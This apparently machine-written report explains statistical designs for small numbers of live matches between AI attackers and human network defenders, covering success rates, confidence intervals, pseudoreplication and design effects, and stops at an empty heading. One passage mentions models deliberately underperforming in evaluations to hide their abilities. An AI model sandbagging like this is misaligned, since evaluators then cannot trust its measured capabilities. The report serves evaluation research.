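# Statistical designs for small numbers of live matches between AI attackers and human defenders

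## What a live attacker–defender match is and why the data are few

A live attacker–defender match is a security test in which one side tries to break into a computer network while the other monitors it and responds. Armed forces and universities hold such matches between teams of people, mostly as training. A match between an AI attacker and human defenders tests whether the AI can complete an intrusion while people try to stop it, which a test on an unattended network cannot show. Each match occupies a skilled team for hours or days, so organisers can run only a few, and the results depend heavily on who defends and on what network. Statistical design means choosing which attackers, teams and networks to pair, how often, and how to analyse the results, so that a small number of matches supports a conclusion of known reliability.

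### One match from start to finish

The organiser first builds a network, usually a cyber range, which is a set of virtual machines that imitates an organisation's systems without touching real ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building its hardest range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows environments inside it, for corporate, management and research use. The network, the objectives and the rules together make up a scenario.

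The attacker then receives a starting point and a goal. On Zero Energy, the AI system began on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The system could reach the network but had no login, and it had to recover the hash (a scrambled stored form) of the research environment's administrator password. A goal this narrow leaves little doubt about whether the attacker succeeded. The attacker consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software through which the model runs commands and keeps notes. Changing either one makes a different attacker.

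Zero Energy had no defenders, so an exercise between people better shows what defenders do. DVIDS's *Sword 26* (2026), an article from the US military's media service, describes training in Tallinn in May 2026. Members of the Estonian Defence Forces, as the attacking "red team", tried to infiltrate simulated power and rail networks. American soldiers, as the defending "blue team", searched those networks for suspicious activity and tried to fix weaknesses before the attackers could use them. If an AI system took the Estonians' place, the exercise would be the kind of match this report covers.

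A live match has a time limit. At the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where college teams defend networks against attackers supplied by the organisers, the 2025 qualifier lasted 8 hours and the regional round 16 hours over two days, according to *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic. Tests without people can use other limits. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each run on a cyber range stops at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A token limit suits a live match poorly because it doesn't set how many hours the defenders have, and a faster model leaves them less time to answer each move.

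The match ends when the attacker reaches the goal, time runs out, or the judge calls a halt. The organiser needs to write down the rule for halting beforehand, because the stopping time can change the result. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a test with AI systems on both sides, the experimenters stopped one match after 6 hours 53 minutes because the attacker had made no significant progress. The defender had kept all 15 hosts (machines on the network) safe. If the match had continued and the attacker had broken in at hour ten, it would have counted against the defence.

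### What the judge records

The simplest outcome to record is whether the attacker reached its goal. Engadget reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A yes-or-no outcome is easy to explain but loses information, because an attack that the defenders stop one move from the end counts the same as one that never got in.

Counting completed steps recovers some of that information. AISI's range "The Last Ones" sets out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completes over 10 runs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* counts compromised hosts instead. Steps differ in difficulty, though, and a count does not show why an attack stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it has too little hacking skill or because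 it cannot sustain a long plan. When people are defending, they may also have caused the stall, and the judge needs their log to recognise this.

Time to detection is the interval between the attacker's first action and the team's first correct report of it. Measuring it requires a definition of "correct", because a team that raises an alarm every ten minutes will eventually be right by chance, and a convention for attacks that nobody notices. If an 8-hour match ends with the attacker still unseen, the time should be recorded as "more than 8 hours", not "8 hours". Statisticians call such an entry censored. Some exercises also show how long the defenders take to recover. *‘There is real pressure’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that during Cyber Coalition 2026, a NATO exercise, one of two Irish teams lost its simulated power grid for 10 or 15 minutes and the other never lost it.

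### Why two matches give different results

The Irish teams defended versions of their own country's systems in the same week, so the gap between them is probably due more to the teams, or to luck, than to the network. Comparing countries is harder. NATO's planners write broad storylines, and each nation tailors them to its own infrastructure, so a country that lost its grid may have had a weaker team or a harder scenario. The same problem arises outside exercises. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent human attackers against two organisations, with very different results. Each organisation had its own staff and its own network, and two engagements are too few to separate the effect of the staff from that of the network.

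The scenario can also differ from what its builders intended. A misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started from a better position than AISI had planned.

The performance of attackers and defenders depends on their tools as well as their skill. In its first student competition, Anthropic's model Claude played the defending side, and the researchers accidentally gave it an outdated version of a command tool, which hindered it. They built sturdier tools for the second competition. Claude's placings, 10th of 28 teams and then 6th of 9, are hard to compare because the software, opponents and match lengths all changed.

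Even with the same attacker, team and scenario, the result can vary by chance from one run to the next. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI attacker took over 6 of 13 hosts on an undefended network in one session and 11 of 13 in another. Some workstations had crashed in the first session, which prevented a full compromise. The experimenter can start an AI system afresh for each rerun, but a human team remembers the last attack and may have learned to stop it.

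### Which trials exist

By early December 2026, few if any scored matches between an AI attacker and a human defending team had been made public. Similar kinds of trial are much more common.

AI attackers mostly meet networks that nobody is defending. AISI says its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy did have automated protection software on its machines, but it had no security operations centre (staff who monitor and respond to alerts) and no incident response by people or AI. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned, according to Help Net Security, that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security operations team.

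When studies include a defender, it is usually another AI system. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compares defended networks with undefended ones in a handful of runs lasting about 4 to 48 hours. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), each entrant in an attack-and-defence contest runs an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time, both on Claude Sonnet 4. Such matches are cheap enough to repeat, but an AI defender's skill may be a poor guide to that of security staff at a hospital or ministry.

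Other trials involve people, but not as defenders against AI attackers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 hosts. The best agent outperformed nine of the ten professionals. The study compared attackers with one another, so it does not measure how well any of them would do against a team trying to stop them. In Anthropic's entries in the student competition, Claude defended against human attackers, but it did not face the same conditions as the human teams. The attackers were less aggressive toward Claude than toward the human teams in the qualifier, and in the regional round Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras.

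The largest gatherings of human defenders are military exercises. *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated centre that organises the exercise, reports more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. Cyber Coalition 2026 had about 1,800 participants, but one of its lead planners told The Irish Times that it does not currently use AI because of security and ethical concerns. A third exercise, Crossed Swords, has introduced AI in stages. In 2025, the organisers had participants plan an operation first without a language model and then with one (Dall and Hladky, 2025, *Exercise Crossed Swords*). The November 2026 edition had more than 250 participants (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*) and included AI agents in its offensive training (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations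 Training*). Participants built, deployed and evaluated the agents under human oversight, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. No large exercise has come closer to a live match between AI attackers and human defenders, but it was training, not a series of scored matches. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an exercise at the Pentagon in which 14 company executives took part. It was further still from a live match, because participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an attack.

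Real intrusions do not make up for the small number of live matches. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so these cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Data are few partly because live matches are expensive. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now need active defenders because AI systems have outgrown simpler tests. They add that such assessments are far more complex and expensive to build and depend on the defenders' skill. Organisers also have limited time to collect matches because models improve quickly. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved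 it on the first attempt. A programme that needs a year to collect enough matches may end with a precise estimate for a model that has already been replaced.

### The 24-match exercise and the terms it needs

In the 24-match exercise, an invented example of these constraints, an organiser has the budget for 24 live matches against human teams. In one version, a single AI attacker plays all of them; in the other, two attackers, A and B, share them. The organiser still has to choose how many teams, scenarios and reruns to use.

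Published prices suggest why the budget might be so small. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If a match lasted that long, a defending team of five (an assumed size) would work a total of 77 hours. At the $60 an hour that *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* gives for professional testers, their time would cost $4,620. Over 24 matches, the attacker would cost about $4,000 and the defenders about $111,000, not including the cost of building a network.

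Suppose the single attacker in the invented exercise reaches its goal in 6 of the 24 matches. Its **success rate** is 6/24, or 25%. This estimates the true rate, the share of matches in which the attacker would succeed over an endless supply of such matches.

**Variance** measures how much individual results scatter around their average. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. Here p is 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

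The **standard error** measures how far the estimated rate would typically differ from the true rate if the organiser repeated the exercise with new matches. It is the square root of the variance divided by the number of matches: √(0.1875/24) = 0.088, or about 9 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many matches. The formula assumes that the 24 results are independent, which they are not if a few teams play many matches each.

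A **confidence interval** expresses this uncertainty as a range. If an exercise were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. For 6 successes in 24 attempts, the interval runs from 12% to 45%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, but the lower limit of its interval is still only 76%.

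A **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated hypothesis were true. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 6 of 24 matches. If its true success rate were 10%, six or more successes would occur with probability 0.028. An organiser who follows the common convention of rejecting a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 would conclude that the true rate is above 10%. The p-value of 0.028 is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

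**Power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Under the convention just described, the organiser rejects the 10% hypothesis only if the attacker succeeds at least six times, since five successes give a p-value of 0.085. An attacker with a true rate of 25% succeeds six or more times with probability 0.58, so the organiser would miss the difference between 10% and 25% in about four exercises out of ten.

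**Log-odds** are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For a 25% success rate this is ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10, and for an even chance it is 0. Statisticians use this scale because log-odds can take any value, whereas probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%. Moving from 25% to 50%, from 50% to 75%, or from 75% to 90% adds 1.10 to the log-odds. The observed log-odds are infinite for an attacker that has won or lost every match, which is a common problem when each attacker plays only a few times.

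## What a claim about AI intrusion ability says, and about which defenders

If an AI attacker succeeds in 6 of 24 matches, the organiser might report that it can break into a defended network, that it does so a quarter of the time, or that it is as good as a human hacker. Each claim needs different evidence, and each must specify the defenders and networks it covers, because the same attacker will do better against some than others.

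### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claim to establish is that the system **can succeed at least once**, because one verified success is enough, however many failures came before. Verifying a success means checking that the attacker reached the goal and recording the conditions, such as the misconfigured router on Zero Energy.

After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI carefully concluded that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It later described the Zero Energy results more boldly, as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That description is fair for the models' hacking skill, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could reveal more, but it would be wrong for their success rate against defended networks, which could easily be lower than on a network nobody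 was watching.

A claim that the system **succeeds at a stated rate** needs a count of all attempts and a rule for handling those that go wrong. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two models solve the range in every *completed* run. If an organiser leaves out runs that crash, and difficult runs crash more often, the reported rate will be too high. A rate also needs a population, the set of teams and scenarios it averages over. When AISI reports 6 completions in 10 attempts on one range and 3 in 10 on another, each rate applies to one range with no defenders.

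To show that a system is **better than another attacker**, the organiser has to run both against the same teams and scenarios, or assign these to them at random. Otherwise one attacker may look stronger because it met weaker teams. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range, and the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance. The ranking could still change against human defenders, for example if the better attacker sets off more alarms.

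A claim that the system is **as good as a human attacker** requires a sample of human attackers as well as a sample of matches. The organiser must also set a margin beforehand for how much worse the system may be and still count as equally good, perhaps 10 percentage points, and then show that the gap is smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial will often miss a large difference.

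No run of failures can establish that a system cannot succeed, partly because a system that can succeed may still lose every match by chance. An attacker with a true success rate of 5% would lose all 24 matches with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Further failures would lower the highest plausible success rate but never bring it to zero.

The other reason is that a trial tests only the attacker as the organiser set it up. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a system's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out its best performance. For example, in the university penetration test in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the AI attacker, ARTEMIS, missed several weaknesses that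 human testers had found. The researchers chose four of these and ran the system again with hints of varying strength, allowing up to two hours for each. It found all four at least once, and in one case it needed only to be told which machine to look at. Two other AI systems in the study refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without refusals.

A model might also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which developers fine-tuned models to imitate the abilities of a weaker model. Better prompting won't expose underperformance by a model that can produce whatever results its evaluator expects.

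Developers who want to rely on an AI's inability to do harm therefore need a wide margin of safety, as *Safety Cases* (2024) argues. The paper describes GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but warns that better scaffolds could later make other systems dangerous. An organiser of live matches could create a margin by giving the attacker a valid login, extra time or a weak opponent. Failure with these advantages would be better evidence of inability than failure under ordinary conditions, but it would still show only that the success rate is probably below some figure for this attacker and this kind of defender.

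### The teams tested and teams like them

Suppose the attacker in the 24-match exercise plays six matches against each of four teams on one network. It never beats the first team, beats the second and third once each, and beats the fourth four times. It again wins 6 of 24 matches, or 25%. Can the organiser conclude that the attacker's success rate is above 10%?

The answer depends on which defenders the claim covers. If it covers only these four teams, which statisticians then call **fixed**, the only uncertainty is how the results would vary if the same teams played again. Dividing p(1 − p) by six for each team, adding the four values, taking the square root and dividing by four gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The observed 25% is about two standard errors above 10%, so the claim has reasonable support.

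If the claim is about teams like these, the organiser treats the teams as **random**, meaning as a sample from a larger population. Another four teams might all resemble the first, or all resemble the fourth, so the standard error has to include the spread between teams. The four success rates have a standard deviation of 29 points, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 14 points. The observed rate is only one standard error above 10%, so the same 24 results do not support the broader claim. Even this calculation is rough, because four teams are too few to estimate well how much teams vary.

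The same problem arises when language models are tested on sets of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as draws from a larger, unseen population of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The problem is harder for organisers of live matches, because a question set may contain hundreds of items while an exercise may have only four teams.

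The calculation for random teams also assumes that the organiser drew the teams at random from the population of interest, which rarely happens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience sampling (recruiting whoever is easiest to reach) as a threat to generalisation. Teams that volunteer for a cyber exercise may be more skilled or motivated than the average team, and no formula applied to their results will correct for that.

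The same question applies to scenarios, and an exercise on one network can't answer it because the data contain no information about how results vary between networks. Zero Energy was a small network on the company's own premises, without the cloud identity services that most organisations rely on. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well on the range, and the software had no updates from September 2026 or later, according to Help Net Security. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence about that network, but Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that they do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

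### What the ARTEMIS ranking covers

The ARTEMIS study shows how easily a result about ten people on one network becomes a claim about people and networks in general. ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks their findings. The researchers tested six existing agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and one combining models from several companies. People and agents worked from the same type of virtual machine. The people had up to 10 hours of active work over four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first 10. They scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and seriousness, then added up the scores.

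The version with several models scored 95.2. One person scored higher, with 111.4, and the other nine scored between 25.4 and 90.0. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2 and came seventh, ahead of five people, the closest by 0.2 points. Three of the existing agents found nothing. The "second overall" result is therefore the best of eight AI entries.

The ranking holds up fairly well as a claim about those people on that network, though the winner had an advantage over the AI from doing a good deal of reconnaissance before the official start. ARTEMIS would still have come second if scored only on seriousness, but third if scored only on technical difficulty.

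The evidence for the broader claim is much weaker. Gray Swan, a security company with which four of the researchers are affiliated, says on its page for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that such agents "can outperform 90% of human professionals". If the ten people were a random sample of professionals, Wilson's method would give an interval from 60% to 98%. But the sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through personal referrals, security communities and professional organisations, then chose ten on the basis of a questionnaire. Seven had discovered publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, so the group may have been stronger than average, in which case the 90% figure could be too low.

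The interval also doesn't account for chance variation in the AI's results. Each version of ARTEMIS ran once under the study's main conditions. The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to the strength of the models, but with one run of each, it could be due to chance. They acknowledge that their samples were too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests.

The ranking might have been different on another network. Eight of the ten people found a way to control Windows machines through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed until it received hints. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the human testers gave up on because their browsers would not load its page. More graphical interfaces would probably have favoured the people, and more outdated servers the AI.

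The study provides the least evidence about defenders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and had agreed to let the attackers work. One of them monitored the network for problems, and when security systems flagged an action that staff would normally have blocked, they approved it by hand. This was a sensible precaution on a network that real people were using, but it means that the scores do not measure how well attackers avoid detection or recover after being thrown out. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, which helps when nobody reacts but could give an attacker away to active defenders.

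*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes the network as "hardened". The university enforced patching and firewalls, but all ten professionals found at least one critical weakness that gave them system or administrator access, and several got in with default passwords. We can reasonably extend the ranking, with an unknown margin of error, to similar agents searching similar university networks whose staff don't intervene. It doesn't show how well ARTEMIS or the professionals would do against a team trying to stop them.

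### Average and worst-case defenders

Some evaluators would object to studying the average defender. Criminals can attack many organisations and profit from breaking into just one, so a regulator may care most about the weakest. On this view, the lenient conditions of the ARTEMIS study are less of a flaw, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

The objection is a good one, and it changes which quantity to estimate. The attacker's average success rate over the four teams in the invented exercise is 25%, and its worst-case rate, against the weakest team, is 4/6, or 67%. A third quantity is the chance that an attacker who tries each team once beats at least one. If the observed rates were the true ones and the attempts were independent, that chance would be 1 − (1 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/3), or 77%.

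The worst-case rate is much harder to estimate than the average. If all four teams were equally good and the attacker's true rate against each was 25%, the highest of the four observed rates would still be about 43% on average, because the organiser would be picking the team with the worst luck. The 67% may therefore exaggerate the weakness of the fourth team. It may also understate the worst-case rate in the wider population, which probably includes teams weaker than any of the four. More matches against the fourth team would correct any exaggeration, but the organiser would have to test more teams to learn how weak defenders can be.

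An undefended range does not settle the matter either, because removing the defenders makes only one part of the scenario as bad as possible. The rest stays as the builders designed it, and Haigh noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

A more practical approach is to define the weak defenders in advance, for example as hospital IT departments with no security staff on duty at night, and to estimate the attacker's average success rate against a sample of them. This is the right population for testing a claim that a system is unlikely to succeed, since an attacker that keeps failing against weak teams will probably fail against stronger ones too. Success against such departments would be very little evidence that a system can beat professional defenders.

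## Why many runs against one defending team count as few

Twenty-four matches between an AI attacker and one hospital's IT department would mostly show how the attacker fares against that hospital, not against hospitals in general. If its staff happen to be good at spotting stolen logins, the attacker may lose every match, and another 24 matches there would only confirm that result. Using one hospital is cheaper than recruiting several, but it gives the organiser little evidence about the others, even with 24 results.

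The unit of replication is the thing an organiser must newly sample for a result to count as an independent repeat. For a claim about hospital IT departments, that unit is the department, so the exercise has one replicate measured 24 times.

### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication, a term from ecology, means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent units. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it as testing for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not repeated the treatment on separate units, or when the repeats are not independent. In one of its examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot faster under 1 metre of water or under 10 by putting eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at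 the same depth might differ just as much, so the data don't support a claim about depth.

Collecting more data makes the error worse. Hurlbert imagined a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, and a field whose two halves happen to hold 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. An experimenter sprays one half and counts beetles in sample plots in both. A test at the usual 5% level should wrongly find an effect in 5% of such experiments. It does so in 6% with 3 samples from each half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300, because a larger sample is more likely to reveal the existing difference between the halves. If the experimenter instead assigns the herbicide at random to many small plots, the error rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

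The same thing happens when attackers A and B are equally good, but A plays all its matches against one team and B plays all of its against another. Suppose the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that matches against the same team have in common, is 0.2. With 12 matches each, a standard test would declare one attacker better in about 27% of exercises. With 100 matches each, it would do so in about two thirds. (Both figures assume that differences between teams follow a bell curve, so they are approximate.)

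Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 48 of the 101 ecological field studies in his survey that used statistical tests. He objected to treating several measurements of one unit as independent replicates in those tests. He did not object to taking the measurements, which give a more precise picture of that unit.

### The design effect

A short derivation shows how much repetition against the same team costs. Call the variance of a single result σ² and the intraclass correlation ρ. Results against different teams are unrelated, but two results against the same team have a covariance of ρσ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With m runs against one team, there are m variances and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of successes is

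mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the runs were independent, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the **design effect**, a term from survey sampling. It stays the same when the organiser averages over several teams with m runs each. Dividing the total number of matches by the design effect gives the **effective sample size**, the number of independent matches that would give the same precision.

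For the 24-match exercise, with an assumed correlation of 0.2 and a success rate of 25%, the results are as follows.

| Teams | Runs per team | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1.0 | 24 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.2 | 20 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 15 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 20.9 |

Extra runs against the same team soon add little information. As m grows, the effective sample size per team approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here. A hundred matches against one hospital would count as 4.8 independent matches, compared with 4.3 for 24 matches.

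A correlation of 0.2 implies large differences between teams. If the average success rate is 25% and teams account for a fifth of the variance, attackers' true success rates against different teams have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Attackers would then succeed less than 10% of the time against many teams and more than 40% of the time against many others.

The design effect also describes real data reasonably well. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a language model on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The simple formula underestimated this increase by 13–21%, mainly because Qiu drew from a limited pool of templates. Drawing most of a small pool leaves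 little uncertainty about the rest of it. The same applies to an organiser who tests six of the eight hospitals that a claim covers.

The right value of ρ is hard to find because no published exercise appears to have measured it for human teams facing an AI attacker. In the invented exercise where the attacker won 0, 1, 1 and 4 of its six matches against four teams, ρ is about 0.3, but four teams are too few to estimate it well. Tests of language models give widely different values. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74 between runs on the same problem. Qiu found 0.74 for problems from the same mathematics template but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. If ρ were 0.03, 24 runs against one team would count as about 14 independent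 matches, but if it were 0.74 they would count as little more than one.

The formula also assumes that the runs against a team are interchangeable. If the team learns from each match, they are not, and no single value of ρ can describe how the runs are related.

### When there is only one team

The last row of the table uses a value of ρ from outside the exercise, because matches against one team can't show how much teams vary. To estimate that variation, a statistician adds up the squared differences between each team's success rate and the average, then divides by the number of teams minus one. With one team, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so there is no estimate. The 24 results show how much outcomes vary around that team's own rate, but not whether the next team would be better or worse.

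In Qiu's programming tests, a bootstrap estimated the uncertainty in a score on 40 tasks by repeatedly drawing whole projects from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating the score. When the 40 tasks came from two projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the score on the full set of 500 tasks only 53% of the time. When they came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because every draw returned the same 40 tasks and the interval had no width.

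Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from other AI systems' earlier results on the same tasks and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly. The widened intervals contained the full score about 95% of the time, even with one project. An organiser of live matches could also take ρ from earlier exercises, but only if somebody had already run a similar exercise against several teams. The interval would still be centred on the result against the one team that took part.

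Using many agents does not solve the problem. Armadin (2026), a company that sells AI-driven attack testing, describes a three-day exercise against what it calls a leading global institution, defended by TENEX.ai, a security company whose human analysts work with AI agents. Armadin reports that 26,000 agents took 17 million actions in 1,300 attacks and found 38 validated paths into the institution's systems. For a claim about institutions in general, the exercise is one replicate. Even if we count each attack as a match, a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes would make the 1,300 attacks equivalent to just under five independent matches. The attacks were not separate attempts, though, because the agents drew on a shared map of the institution's weaknesses.

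If Armadin's account is accurate, the exercise is good evidence that its system can succeed at least once against a defended organisation, but it can't support an estimate of the success rate. Running one large trial is still reasonable, since it may be all that is feasible. Hurlbert accepted unreplicated experiments on whole lakes and watersheds for that reason, and objected only when researchers applied significance tests to them as though they had replicates. Hurlbert later added, in a reply to critics, that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments.

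### Counting people instead of rounds

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) avoids the same problem by choosing the right unit in a game where people defend against an AI. The study recruited 83 online workers with jobs in software or IT, of whom 80 finished. Each played 40 rounds against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In each round, the player chose one of six points on a simulated cloud network to protect, and the attacker chose one to target. Half the players saw only the payoffs, while the other half also saw estimates of where an attack might spread.

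The 80 players completed 3,200 rounds, but Aref and colleagues treated each player as the experimental unit, with 40 in each version of the game. Players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, and players without them protected 85.3%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Treating rounds as independent would have overstated the precision of this comparison. If rounds by the same player had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be 2.95, and the 1,600 rounds in each version would give as much information as about 540 independent rounds.

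The rounds also differed, because the attacker moved at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten and 8% of the time in the last ten. An average over all 40 rounds mostly measures defence against an attacker that is still exploring.

More players would not fix the two remaining weaknesses. Workers picked which version to play, so the groups may have differed from the start. Everyone defended the same small network, so the experiment has 80 replicates for a claim about people like these but only one for a claim about networks. Aref and colleagues also compared the players with two automated defenders, each run 40 times from different random starting points, but chose not to test those differences for significance because they considered a run of a program and a person to be different kinds of unit.

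### What to do with a handful of teams

The simplest remedy, which Hurlbert recommended, is to reduce each team to a single number, such as its success rate, and analyse those numbers. Six teams with four matches each then give six data points. With so few, a 95% interval must extend further than the usual 1.96 standard errors on either side, because the standard error is uncertain. If the team rates are roughly bell-shaped, Student's t distribution gives the right multiplier, which is 2.57 for six teams, 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two.

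For the four invented teams, the standard error of 14.4 points gives an interval around 25% that runs from below zero to 71%. A success rate cannot be negative, so the bell-curve assumption fits badly with only four teams, one of which the attacker never beat. Still, an organiser who reports 12% to 45%, the interval for 24 independent matches, claims much more precision than the results support.

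**Cluster-robust standard errors** keep the individual matches in the analysis. The calculation starts from the ordinary variance and, for every pair of matches against the same team, adds the product of the two results' differences from the overall average. These products are mostly positive when matches against a team tend to go the same way, which increases the standard error, and they roughly cancel when the matches are unrelated.

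*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into mainstream AI evaluation in 2024. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. *evalci* (2026) is software that applies the method to AI evaluations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of model behaviour, counted 195 rows of results as 75 units because many rows shared a prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that treating five runs of each programming problem as independent made intervals for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

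These tests had dozens or hundreds of groups. With few groups, cluster-robust standard errors are also too small. For the four invented teams, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 12.6 points, which is above the 8.8 from treating matches as independent but below the 14.4 from team averages. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) found that standard tests using these errors reject true hypotheses too often when there are 5 to 30 groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and puts the error rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. Few exercises will have 50 teams. According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the method may also fail when a few groups are much larger than the rest, or when only a few groups receive the treatment.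 The second condition would apply if attacker B played only two of the teams.

Cameron and colleagues showed that bootstrap methods could bring a 10% error rate down to the intended 5%. The best known for small numbers of groups is the **wild cluster bootstrap**. To test whether an attacker's true success rate is 10%, the organiser:

1. subtracts 10% from every result and divides the average of these differences by its cluster-robust standard error;
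2. tosses a coin for each team and, on tails, reverses the sign of all that team's differences together;
3. recalculates the ratio, then repeats the tosses many times or works through every possible combination;
4. takes as the p-value the share of combinations whose ratio is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Reversing the signs of all of a team's results together preserves the correlation among its matches, but it limits the number of possible combinations. Four teams have 2⁴ = 16, and each combination has a mirror image equally far from zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. With five teams it is 0.063, and with six it is 0.031. An organiser with fewer than six teams cannot reach the 0.05 threshold this way, whatever the match results. This limit is fair, because four teams can show little about all the others.

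### Recounting an attack-and-defence contest

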